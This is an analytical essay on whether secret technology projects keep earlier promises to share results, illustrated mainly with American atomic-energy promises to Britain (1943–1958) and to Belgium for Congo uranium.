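# Do secret technology projects keep their earlier promises to share the results?

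## What counts as a promise to share, and how to tell whether it was kept

Governments and companies that develop a powerful technology in secret often promise, before they know whether it will work, to share the results. They may offer knowledge, a finished product or part of the profits. Such promises go back at least to the atomic bomb, and the firms now building advanced AI make them too.

In September 1944, U.S. President Franklin Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill initialled a secret memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's estate in New York. It provided for "full collaboration" between their governments on atomic energy for military and commercial purposes, to continue after Japan's defeat. The quoted wording comes from the copy in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, which Churchill sent to the Americans in 1945. By August 1946 the bomb had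 worked and the war was over. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act, then allowed "no exchange of information with other nations" about industrial uses until Congress declared that international safeguards were in place.

### The terms

A project is secret if it withholds its methods, results or contracts from people who were promised a share. States do this by classifying information. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the 1946 Act was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information. Companies do it by keeping trade secrets and leaving contracts unpublished. A famous project is still secret in this sense if outsiders cannot see how it works or who has a claim on it.

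A distribution promise is a statement, made before anyone knows the project's outcome, that people outside the project will get the technology, its products or its profits. The timing matters because a government that announces free access to a finished system already knows how much it is giving up.

Success is the point at which the technology works and keeping the promise means giving something up. The trigger is the event that makes the promise due. The two can happen at different times, and a long gap between success and the trigger gives the promisor time to reconsider. In the Hyde Park memorandum, the trigger was the defeat of Japan, which came some weeks after the first bomb exploded.

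An exit clause is wording that lets the promisor narrow, postpone or end the promise. The Hyde Park clause was strict because the collaboration could end only by joint agreement. The 1946 Act has a much looser one. It promises, as one of its purposes, to share industrial information with other countries on a reciprocal basis once "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive use exist, but Congress kept the power to decide when they did.

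Leverage, finally, is something the promisor still needs from the beneficiary after success, such as ore, markets or legal consent.

### How firmly a promise binds

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines commitment as an actor making it impossible to go back on a course of action, or ensuring that it would lose significantly by doing so. Promises to share vary widely by that measure, and five grades are enough to sort them.

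The weakest kind of promise is a stated hope, for example that a technology will benefit everyone, because no one can show that the speaker failed to keep it. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) counted a statement as a pledge only if evidence could settle whether the action or outcome had occurred. They excluded "We support fair treatment for all", along with firmer-sounding sentences that were equally vague.

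A public pledge is specific enough to check, but it names no one who can sue to enforce it. Under guiding principles that the UN International Law Commission adopted in 2006, a state's public declaration may still create legal obligations if it shows a will to be bound, and other states may rely on it. The principles cite the 1974 Nuclear Tests case, in which the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. The principles do not cover companies.

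A party to a contract can sue for damages if the promise is broken, but outsiders usually cannot. A supply agreement between a government and a manufacturer therefore does little for people in a third country who expected to benefit.

Treaties and statutes bind the state itself, outlast the people who signed them, and override weaker promises. The 1946 Act gave way only to treaties that the Senate approved and agreements that Congress approved later, so it overrode a 1944 memorandum that two people had initialed. But legislatures can change their own laws. Congress rewrote the Act completely in August 1954, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Development and Control of Atomic Energy* (2009).

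The highest of the five grades is an ownership stake, which means something the beneficiary already holds, such as shares, a plant or a working copy. To break this kind of promise, the promisor has to take something away, while it can break the other four kinds by doing nothing. The order is only a rule of thumb, because a statute with a generous exit clause can be weaker than a plain public pledge.

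### Why a promisor may change its mind

The standard explanation is time inconsistency, meaning that a promise worth making before success may no longer be worth keeping afterward. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a government that doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will put up no levees. If people believed the announcement, they would live elsewhere. But they expect that once the houses are there, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. So they build, and army engineers then put up the levees.

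Their second example is closer to secret technology. A government promises patent protection so that people will invent. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, and the promise has become an obstacle. The temptation there is to share too much, where a secret project is tempted to share too little, but the steps are the same:

1. Before success the promisor needs something from others, such as raw material, expertise or political consent, and promises a share to get it.
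2. The beneficiary helps, and the project succeeds.
3. The help now lies in the past, and nothing the promisor does can undo it. What remains is the cost of sharing.
4. A promisor that decides afresh at this point prefers to keep the technology. A beneficiary that sees this coming helps less at the start, which leaves the promisor worse off than if it had been able to tie its own hands.

Kydland and Prescott's two-period model has the same logic in symbols. Applied to a secret project, let π₁ and π₂ be the promisor's policy before and after success, let x₁ and x₂ be what the beneficiary does in each period, and let S be the value of the whole course of events to the promisor. The beneficiary's early help depends on the policy it expects later, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), and its later conduct is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). The best plan, seen from the start, satisfies

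∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁) = 0.

The first two terms capture the effects of sharing after success, and the last captures how the expectation of sharing affected the help given beforehand. A promisor that chooses π₂ after success ignores the last term, because x₁ is already fixed, so it generally chooses a different policy from the one it would have chosen beforehand. The two policies are the same only if the promise never influenced the beneficiary or the help made no difference.

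All of this can happen without bad faith. The planner in the model wants the best for society and takes the whole future into account, but nothing in the model makes later decision-makers give weight to the expectations their predecessors relied on.

Between states the problem is worse, because no court can compel them to keep a promise. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) considered a state A whose chance of winning a war against B will rise from p₁ to p₂. A would like to promise restraint so that B does not attack before the shift. But B knows that afterwards A will demand a harsher settlement and B will have to accept it. In the model, B does better to fight at once if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where c is B's cost of war and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight each side gives to the next period relative to the present one. A breakthrough in a secret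 project can shift power in this way, though a state denied the results it was promised is more likely to start a rival project than a war.

Fearon stresses that B can distrust A without doubting A's character, since in the model "states understand each other's motivations perfectly well". In one remedy the article describes, the rising state hands over some of its new strength in advance, as European powers did when they let rivals take compensating territory. This is a reason to rank ownership stakes highest.

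### A rule, with invented numbers

Promises sometimes hold without a court to enforce them. The economist Lester Telser wrote in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980) that a party stops cooperating only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. Telser assumed that no outsider imposes penalties. With penalties added, the promisor keeps its word when the expected penalties plus the value of future cooperation exceed the harm it expects from sharing. Penalties include damages, retaliation, lost votes and embarrassment. The harm includes lost profit and any danger the promisor sees in others having the technology.

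The figures below are invented, in arbitrary units of value to the promisor.

| | Before success, in secret | After success, in the open | After success, in secret | After success, in secret, with strong leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sharing | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sanction if outsiders establish a breach | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Chance that they establish it | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
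| Expected sanction | 12 | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Value of future cooperation | 80 | 50 | 50 | 95 |
| Sanction plus cooperation | 92 | 110 | 62 | 107 |
| Result | kept | kept | broken | kept |

Before a project succeeds, the promisor gives up little by keeping the promise and needs help, so secrecy hardly matters. After it succeeds, the promisor must give up ten times as much, and the beneficiary is less useful. An open project still keeps its promise, but only narrowly, while a secret one breaks it unless the beneficiary still has something the promisor badly wants.

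The 0.2 is the product of three chances: that outsiders know of the promise (say 0.8), that they then learn the technology works (0.5), and that, knowing both, they can show the promisor has not shared it (0.5). The table also assumes that the beneficiary notices the breach and withdraws its cooperation. A government waiting for blueprints will notice, but a general public that has never heard the technology works will not, so secrecy then shrinks both terms, to 0.2 × (60 + 50) = 22. Telser (1987) made the same point in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, tying the loss of future benefits to detection of the violation.

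Each of the three links can fail in practice. The text of the promise can go missing. An editors' note to Churchill's letter records that after Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the Hyde Park memorandum and asked the British for a photocopy. Secrecy can also deprive a beneficiary of a forum. Under Article 102 of the Charter of the United Nations, a party to an unregistered treaty may not invoke it before any UN organ. *Secret Treaties in International Law and the Faith of States* points out that an injured state can still take countermeasures or go to courts outside the UN system. But only a state that knows it has been wronged can use those remedies, so they don't help people who never learned of the treaty.

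Breaking a public promise does not always bring a penalty. Lu (2025) examined 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting carbon emissions ended in 2020. Eighty-eight firms missed their targets, and another 320 firms' targets disappeared. The media covered only three of the failures, and share prices showed no significant reaction. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, suggests that a lack of public awareness and transparency may be the reason. These promises were public and concerned a quantity that firms can measure, so a promise about a classified reactor or an unreleased AI model would probably receive less scrutiny.

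### Five questions for each case

Anyone who wants to judge a distribution promise needs answers to five questions.

1. Who promised what to whom, and with which trigger and exit clause?
2. How much was secret: the promise, the technology, the contracts, or all of them?
3. Did the technology succeed?
4. What did the beneficiary receive, when, and on what terms?
5. What explains the result?

Deciding what counts as a promise is harder than it looks. When nine researchers working with Thomson and colleagues marked the pledges in part of one Canadian manifesto, any two of them agreed on average about 74 percent of the time. When seven researchers graded 40 pledges as fully, partially or not fulfilled, average agreement was 93 percent. But the graders all worked from the same file of evidence, which the specialist on each country had put together, and assembling that file is most of the difficulty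 when the project is secret.

It also matters whether the person who makes a promise controls the decision later. Models of commitment usually treat a government as a single actor, but a president made the 1944 promise and a legislature passed the 1946 law. In the election data, parties that governed alone kept more of their pledges than parties in coalitions. British governments, all single-party majorities, at least partly kept 494 of 575 pledges.

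The third question separates broken promises from untested ones. If the technology never worked, or the event that was supposed to trigger sharing never happened, the promisor's failure to share is no evidence about its good faith. The fourth question needs an answer in degrees rather than a yes or no, since a promisor may deliver late, at a price, or in a weaker version.

Judging whether projects keep their promises requires a baseline, because people tend to assume that most promises are broken. Governing parties in the twelve countries that Thomson and colleagues studied fulfilled 59 percent of their pledges at least partially (5,044 of 8,547). The rate was 89 percent for pledges to leave something as it was and about 56 percent for pledges to change something. If the pattern carries over, a promise to refrain from something, such as enforcing a patent, should be easier to keep than a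 promise to deliver. Election pledges are public and voters can punish a breach, so these rates probably overstate how often secret projects keep their promises.

### What ten cases can and cannot support

Ten cases, from the atomic bomb to today's AI developers, are too few for statistics, and they overlap. Four concern atomic energy, and in six the American government made the main promises. A pattern across the cases could therefore reflect American politics rather than technology projects in general.

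The cases are also ones that left written records. Declassification, lawsuits and angry beneficiaries all produce such records, so the sample may over-represent broken promises. But promisors like to publicise the promises they kept, and it is hard to say which bias is larger.

Some secret promises have probably never surfaced. Roosevelt and Churchill also met at Hyde Park in June 1942, with atomic cooperation on their agenda. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on their conversations there reports that no official record of what they said has been found. Only recollections remain, including Churchill's account of talking informally while Roosevelt drove him around the estate. For these reasons, the share of the ten promises that held is a poor estimate of how often secret projects keep their promises. The cases are better evidence of what leads a promise to be kept or broken: what the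 promisor still needed after success, who could see the breach, and what the promisor had to give up by sharing.

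## American wartime promises to share atomic energy with Britain, 1943 to 1958

Britain started ahead of the United States. In July 1941 a group of its senior scientists, the Maud Committee, set out how to build a uranium bomb, and by September Churchill and the chiefs of staff had decided to build one. Roosevelt proposed a joint project that autumn, but the British showed no enthusiasm. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* attributes this to their scientific lead and to an imperial outlook that kept them from seeing that they lacked the means. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had also warned that the owner of an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and he did not want Britain to be at the mercy of even a country he trusted.

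A year later Britain could not spare the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project. The Americans now had less to gain from sharing. In February 1943 Churchill complained that the American War Department wanted reports of British experiments while refusing any information about its own (Churchill, 1943, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*).

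### What the two texts promised

Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute at Quebec on August 19, 1943. According to Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised never to use the bomb against each other. They also promised not to use it against others, or pass information to others, without each other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would run the collaboration from Washington.

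The agreement promised the least about plant design, which Britain would most want to know about after the war. Members of the committee and their immediate advisers would exchange all information. Scientists working on the same part of the problem would exchange information fully. For the design and operation of large plants, the two sides would make whatever ad hoc arrangements would complete the project soonest.

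Under the fourth clause, the president would set the terms on which Britain shared in any post-war industrial or commercial advantages, because the United States was bearing most of the cost of production. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". This was a very wide exit clause, since the president decided both what to give and whether it was enough. Churchill defended it in the House of Commons in April 1954, saying he had been sure that a commercial monopoly would never be in America's interest (Hansard, 1954).

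The Hyde Park memorandum of September 1944 went much further, since it carried full collaboration into peacetime and the president could not end it alone. It also excluded all other countries. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had been urging Roosevelt and Churchill to be open with other countries about atomic weapons, hoping to avoid a postwar arms race. By Brown's account, Roosevelt was sympathetic until Churchill talked him out of it. The memorandum's first paragraph rejects the idea of informing the world with a view to international control. Its third, as printed in the Nuclear Museum's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), orders enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to prevent leaks, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill had wanted an Anglo-American monopoly that would secure the peace as well as win the war, according to a history published by OSTI, the U.S. Energy Department's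 information office. Roosevelt therefore promised to share with Britain instead of more widely, and the Soviet Union, then an ally of both countries, was to get nothing.

### How the promise failed, 1944 to 1946

The officials who would have had to carry out the 1944 promise did not know of it. Brown may slightly overstate this in writing that Roosevelt never disclosed the text to any member of his government. The State Department's editors found that Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, mentioned the conversation that led to it, and according to a note on Churchill's copy, Leahy was given another copy to pass to Cherwell. A copy survives in Roosevelt's papers, although Sweeney (2018), in the blog post *The perils of codewords*, repeats a story that filing clerks lost the American copy because they took "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, to mean torpedo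 tubes.

The British government was hardly better informed. Churchill refused to consult even the ministers for the army, navy and air force, according to *The Nuclear Certificate*. In 1954 he agreed in the Commons that the War Cabinet had been told only that an agreement existed. According to Hansard, he added that the records showed an official had crossed out the words "Tube Alloys" in red ink.

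The Americans did keep one of the Quebec promises during the war. They needed Britain's consent to use the bomb on Japan, as the State Department's editors point out, and they obtained it. This promise was easy to keep because Churchill also wanted the bomb used.

When the war ended, the Americans told the British that they would stop sharing information until the two governments had made new arrangements. The new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, went to Washington, where he, President Harry Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, issued a public declaration about international control of atomic energy. The next day, November 16, 1945, they signed a short memorandum of intent. It called for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" among the three countries and left the committee to work out the details.

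R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, gave the American account of what happened next in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The Americans drafted a new agreement to replace the Quebec Agreement. It would have given each country the information its own atomic programme required. They then had second thoughts for two reasons. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties, so the new agreement might become public just as the United States was asking the UN to control atomic energy. Britain had also announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and these would be badly exposed in another war.

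In April 1946 the British suggested recording the cooperation in the committee's minutes instead of a treaty. The Americans, with Canadian support, answered that this too would change the Quebec terms and that they would have to report it to the UN. The talks collapsed on April 15.

Attlee appealed to Truman the next day, arguing that "full and effective" had to mean at least a full exchange of information and a fair division of material. Truman printed his reply of April 20 in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs. He wrote that the phrase was "very general", and that he would not have signed if anyone had told him it would oblige the United States to help build another atomic plant. According to Arneson, Truman took the words to cover only basic scientific information.

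Attlee answered in June that Britain had put its scientists into the American project, and concentrated its own efforts on radar and jet engines, because it trusted that the results would be freely available. He argued that the two countries should keep pooling information because they were still cooperating on uranium supplies, where the Americans gained most.

Attlee pressed Mackenzie King to take a firm line, but the Canadian government replied only that it had given the Americans full information about its own work. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, thought this reply was a way to avoid interpreting the phrase.

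Congress was by then close to settling the question. Senator Brien McMahon's bill had originally left room for some scientific exchange with other countries. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project there, went to prison. Brown reports that the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section soon became "Control of Information". The final Act, which Truman signed on August 1, made death a possible penalty for passing on restricted data, civilian as well as military.

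Senator McMahon had not known about the Quebec Agreement. According to Hansard, Churchill showed it to him at the British embassy in Washington on January 8, 1952. Churchill later told the Commons that McMahon had said at once that there would have been no McMahon Act if he had seen the agreement. In public, McMahon said more guardedly that "a series of unfortunate circumstances" had kept the wartime agreements from his committee, and that Congress might now rethink the matter.

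Earlier disclosure to Congress probably would not have preserved Britain's access to American atomic information. Congress learned of the Quebec terms only in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), and leading senators responded by trying to get rid of them. They were alarmed by the clause giving Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. Congress might have been more sympathetic in early 1946, when relations with the Soviet Union were better, but the veto would have been just as hard to defend.

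### What uranium bought back in 1948

Britain still had leverage through its share of uranium ore. The two governments bought uranium together, most importantly from the Belgian Congo under a secret wartime agreement with Belgium, and from July 1946 they split new supplies equally. Britain had little use yet for its half, while the American bomb programme was running short.

Meanwhile, in January 1947, a small group of ministers in Attlee's government had secretly decided to build a British bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told them that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

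By the autumn the Americans wanted to talk. Forrestal, in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*, listed their aims: to end the British veto, to move most of Britain's uranium to Canada or the United States, and to secure future supplies. Senator Arthur Vandenberg said that if the talks failed, he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain. The threat was serious because Britain was nearly bankrupt and was counting on the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe. Lovett (1947), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, explained that the State Department had brought the talks forward to keep uranium out of the congressional debate on the plan.

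The British negotiators arrived with orders not to give up any of their stockpile. Halfway through the talks, they went home to consult and came back ready to agree. The two sides reached a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement meant to be temporary, dated January 7, 1948. Lovett (1948) reported the terms to Congress in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*.

| The United States received | Britain received |
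|---|---|
| All uranium from the Congo for two years | Exchange of information in nine agreed areas, within the limits of American law |
| 250 tons already on the way to Britain | Enough ore for its current projects |
| A claim on most of Britain's stockpile of about 3,200 tons | A continuing seat on the Combined Policy Committee |
| An end to the British veto over using the bomb | |

Lovett told the committee, "We stand to learn more than we give." Arneson later conceded that in practice the United States had shared less than the British wanted, and blamed the 1946 Act.

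The deal took the form of a minute of a committee meeting. The British had proposed this form in April 1946, and the Americans had rejected it because of Article 102. Lovett now praised it for putting everything in one package without being a treaty. The UN talks had stalled by then, so publicity would have done less damage. Even so, Article 102 seems to have been an obstacle mainly when the United States had little to gain from an agreement.

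According to the State Department's *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952), the *modus vivendi* voided all earlier atomic agreements among the three governments, with certain exceptions. This formally ended the Hyde Park promise, which could end only by joint agreement. The United States had stopped keeping that promise more than two years earlier.

### Was it bad faith?

In late 1953 the British ambassador in Washington, Roger Makins, confided that Churchill was brooding over what he saw as broken promises by both Roosevelt and Truman, according to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Counselor of the Department of State (MacArthur)*. Makins himself disagreed, saying the wartime agreements were "obviously for the duration of hostilities". His concession carries some weight because he had been a joint secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, but he was also trying to protect negotiations that were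 going well.

Arneson made much the same case for the Americans, arguing that the Quebec Agreement's only purpose was to finish the bomb as soon as possible for the sake of common safety in the war. This is a fair reading of the promise to exchange information, which both the preamble and the fifth clause tie to completing the project. But it doesn't fit the rest of the agreement. The promises about using the bomb have no time limit, and the fourth clause is entirely about the post-war period. The Americans also thought they had to negotiate the veto away in 1947, which would have been odd if the whole agreement had expired with the war.

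The argument that the promises covered only wartime fails for the Hyde Park memorandum, which expressly covered peacetime. A better defence is that Truman never made that promise himself. But American officials asked for a copy of the memorandum in the summer of 1945, so his administration had a chance to learn what Roosevelt had agreed. Oddly, in Truman's account of their 1946 correspondence, he and Attlee argued about the Quebec Agreement and the November 1945 memorandum, and neither mentioned Hyde Park by name.

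Truman signed the November memorandum, and his narrow reading of it is hard to reconcile with the draft his own officials then wrote, which covered the information each country's programme required. But "full and effective cooperation" is vague, and Attlee's reply, as Truman reports it, does not show that anyone explained the British reading to Truman before he signed. The evidence suggests that Truman was more careless than deceitful. Roosevelt is harder to excuse, because he made a promise meant to outlast the war and did not tell the people who would have to keep it.

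Secrecy also spared the Americans any public embarrassment. When a British MP, Raymond Blackburn, revealed some of the Quebec terms in October 1945, Truman told reporters that the three countries were in "equal partnership" on atomic energy. In 1951 Attlee's government asked to publish the agreement, but Washington refused (Hansard, 1951). Churchill, then in opposition, accepted that Britain could not publish without American consent. He released the text in April 1954, after President Dwight Eisenhower agreed.

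### Spies, Sputnik and the agreement of 1958

After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain asked for complete collaboration, including on weapons. The United States already had its uranium and was in no hurry. In February 1950, Klaus Fuchs was exposed as a Soviet spy. Fuchs, the head of theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, had passed the Soviets material he acquired while working at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, recalled that the talks went into "a deep freezer".

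Bruno Pontecorvo, another Harwell physicist, disappeared to the Soviet Union in October 1950. Donald Maclean, who defected in 1951, had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington and served as a secretary of the Combined Policy Committee. His name appears at the end of the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947), which records the meeting that opened the uranium talks.

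The spy cases don't explain the original breach, though they made American caution look reasonable. The Americans had stopped sharing before the public heard of any spies, and Truman did not mention espionage in the passages he printed from his April 1946 reply. The Canadian affair helped make the 1946 Act stricter, and the Fuchs case made it much harder to relax.

Even a promise to consult did not last. On December 7, 1950, during the Korean War, Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it. Jessup (1950) recorded the exchange in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*. The next day Truman's advisers reminded him of the trouble over the Quebec veto and drafted a communiqué without the commitment.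 American officials then asked the British to strike the original statement from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they sent to Washington but kept it in their own.

In January 1952 Churchill went to Washington expecting to shame the Truman administration into giving Britain a reasonable share, but he achieved nothing tangible. Britain tested its own atomic bomb that October, with little American help beyond what its scientists had learned in the wartime project, which was the only part of its share that the United States could not take back. A month later the Americans exploded a thermonuclear device, and Britain was behind again. In 1954 Churchill's government decided to build a hydrogen bomb. Congress relaxed the atomic energy law the same year, but Britain gained little from it.

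Fear of falling behind finally changed American minds. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and Americans felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Eisenhower to suggest that their countries pool their efforts. Within weeks the two leaders met in Washington and issued a Declaration of Common Purpose, in which they promised a fresh start. Britain exploded its first true hydrogen bomb that November. In the summer of 1958 Congress allowed the president to share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement.

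Sputnik explains the timing, since the leaders reached their understanding before Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test. The bomb helps to explain why Britain qualified when other allies did not. Once the British could build hydrogen bombs, the United States protected very little by keeping secrets from them, and they had their own designs to trade.

It is debatable how good a bargain the revived relationship was for Britain. Holmes (2016) concludes in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, a master's thesis that draws on newly released documents, that the relationship favoured the Americans and ended Britain's pursuit of an independent deterrent. Roosevelt had promised Britain continued collaboration without requiring it to build anything first. By the time the Americans offered military collaboration on a similar scale, Britain had paid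 for its own reactors, atomic bomb and hydrogen bomb.

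## The secret promise of atomic power to Belgium for Congo uranium, 1944 to 1962

Most of the uranium that Britain and the United States bargained over in 1947 came from the Belgian Congo, and Belgium had its own promise in return. On September 26, 1944, a week after Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, sent a memorandum of agreement to the American ambassador in London, John Winant. Winant accepted it for both the United States and Britain the same day in *The American Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant) to the Belgian Minister*, and this exchange of letters constituted the agreement.

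### The terms of the bargain

*The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944) committed Belgium to ensure delivery of ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide. The seller acted for the mining company Union Minière du Haut Katanga, and the buyer was the Combined Development Trust, a joint Anglo-American agency. The American and British governments had first refusal on all the Congo's uranium and thorium during the contract and for ten years afterward. Belgium could keep reasonable amounts for its own research and industry, but not for producing energy.

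Under Article 9(a), if the American and British governments decided to use ore obtained under the agreement as a commercial source of energy, they would admit Belgium "to participation in such utilization on equitable terms". Under 9(b), Belgium would use the ore for energy only after consulting the two governments and getting their consent. Article 10 made the agreement a military secret.

The promise in 9(a) depended on a decision by the two governments that had made it. Had it depended instead on the opening of the first commercial atomic power station, anyone could have seen when it was due. A decision was easier to postpone. The wording also covered only ore obtained under the agreement. Read literally, it let the two governments use the Congo's uranium in bombs, run their power stations on uranium from elsewhere, and owe Belgium nothing. The text also did not define participation or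 equitable terms.

Article 9(b) had no such conditions. It bound Belgium at once, so Belgium could not use its own ore to develop atomic power without its partners. But Belgium had leverage, because the buyers would want its ore for at least another decade. It was also paid for the ore, regardless of what happened with 9(a).

### Spaak asks for Belgium's share

Early in 1947 Spaak asked the Americans to let Belgian scientists come and research industrial uses of atomic energy. The British Foreign Office had already prepared a reply. Nine months earlier Attlee had protested to Truman about a narrow reading of "full and effective cooperation", but his officials now read the promise to Belgium just as narrowly. They argued that 9(a) covered the use of atomic energy but not research into it. Since nobody had yet decided to use uranium commercially, they proposed to tell Spaak that they fully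 adhered to the promise but that it was not yet operative.

The British reading of the words is hard to fault. George Marshall, the American secretary of state, agreed with it, but he told the ambassador privately that the American objection rested primarily on the McMahon Act (Marshall, 1947, *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Belgium*). Under the British reading alone, Belgium would only have had to wait for the technology to work, but the Act could have stopped the Americans from sharing it even then.

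Spaak tried again in May with a memorandum, which Kirk (1947) forwarded to Washington in *The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*. Spaak asked what form the two governments meant to give their promise, and called the provision "of paramount importance for Belgium". He also asked whether anyone seriously objected to publishing the agreement, since everybody knew where the Congo's uranium went and he thought secrecy was likely to do more harm than publishing the text.

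On June 4, the ambassador, Alan Kirk, took the matter to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American programme. Gullion (1947) recorded the meeting in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kirk had told Spaak that the United States would do whatever the McMahon Act allowed, and Spaak had answered that the Act unfortunately conflicted with "the 'treaty'". Kirk wanted to tell the Belgians clearly that they would share in industrial atomic energy, but that it would not arrive as soon as they believed.

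The commissioners were comfortable with the second statement because they knew of no industrial plant in operation and expected none for a long time, except as a stunt. They had more difficulty with the first. The chairman, David Lilienthal, said that plants for industrial power were in many respects identical to those needed for making bombs, so helping Belgium build one raised the question of whether to put such plants in Europe at all. He did not think anyone should elaborate on this point to Spaak. The commission's lawyer agreed that it would be unwise to dwell on it, since someone might yet find a way to keep the two uses apart. Those at the meeting also discussed sending Belgium some radioactive isotopes soon, as good public relations.

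So in June 1947 Spaak knew about the legal obstacle but not the military one, which was likely to last longer. Lilienthal's worry was reasonable, and a government that promises to share technology may honestly discover later that sharing is dangerous. But Belgium could hardly negotiate safeguards to address the military objection without knowing about it.

Belgium also had less leverage than it seemed to, because the commissioners had little reason to fear that it would cut off the uranium. Kirk had assured them that the Belgian government and Union Minière would stand by the contract and would not interfere with deliveries or prices.

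### A secret that everybody knew

The pressure on the Americans came mostly from the Belgian parliament. When Paul Libois, a Communist senator and physics professor, asked what was happening to the uranium, Spaak replied only that Belgium had put it at the Allies' disposal during the war, that the arrangement was still in effect, and that its revision would depend on the UN's decisions. According to Time's *Atomic Age Pure Science*, this was all he "felt free to answer". Spaak's answer closely followed a statement that the American and British ambassadors had drafted for him, which did not mention the promise of a share.

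The Americans wanted silence because they feared Soviet diplomats would use the contracts as propaganda at the UN, and Kirk did not think the Belgians understood this. The secrecy probably hid less from Moscow than from Belgian voters. Donald Maclean, who later defected to the Soviet Union, was the British diplomat who passed the Foreign Office's reading of 9(a) to the State Department in January 1947.

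In August 1949 the Belgian prime minister, Gaston Eyskens, told the Senate that no secret treaty bound Belgium to reserve its uranium for a foreign power, United Press reported in *Disposal Of Congo Uranium Ore*. The next month, days after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, his foreign minister, Paul van Zeeland, went to the State Department to discuss the wording of the 1944 agreement. Arneson's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that van Zeeland and the Belgian ambassador discussed how to translate the word "agreement" and settled on *accord*. They were satisfied that the document was an agreement and not a treaty, although Belgian officials had called it a treaty when they wanted the Americans to honour it.

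Van Zeeland also suggested, only as examples, that a research reactor might be safer in the Congo if one in Belgium was unsafe, or that Belgian scientists might join part of the American reactor programme.

### Eight million dollars, and then a tax

Three-power talks opened in Washington on January 30, 1950. They were confidential, but the N.Z. Press Association's *Uranium Output of Belgian Congo* reported their opening. The Americans and British offered technical help and assured van Zeeland orally that they would consider providing money once Belgium had a definite atomic programme. Belgium then broadened its request to include the Congo's defence and social and economic programmes there. By March 1951 a Belgian minister was complaining to the American ambassador about having to give the Senate "an evasive and dilatory reply" about uranium, according to a telegram published by the State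 Department (1951).

That April, the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom* said that 9(a) would be impossible to carry out "for an appreciable time to come" because commercial atomic energy did not exist yet. In keeping with the spirit of the clause, the two governments offered to add $8 million to the price of the ore over four years to fund Belgian atomic research. They refused to tie uranium to wider aid for the Congo, and pointed Belgium to other American aid programmes instead.

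They expected to buy about 10,000 short tons over the four years for between $68 million and $78 million, of which $18 million would go to the Congo in export taxes. The $8 million offer would add 40 cents a pound to the price, or between 10 and 12 percent. They had also committed $13 million to developing the Shinkolobwe mine, where the ore came from.

They defended the price by arguing that uranium had no world market, so the price could only be based on the cost of production. That was true, partly because the 1944 agreement gave two allied buyers first refusal on an exceptionally rich deposit. They also argued that Belgium already benefited from the weapons made with its ore. This was a serious point in 1951, during the Korean War, but it concerned defence, and 9(a) had promised Belgium a share in atomic power.

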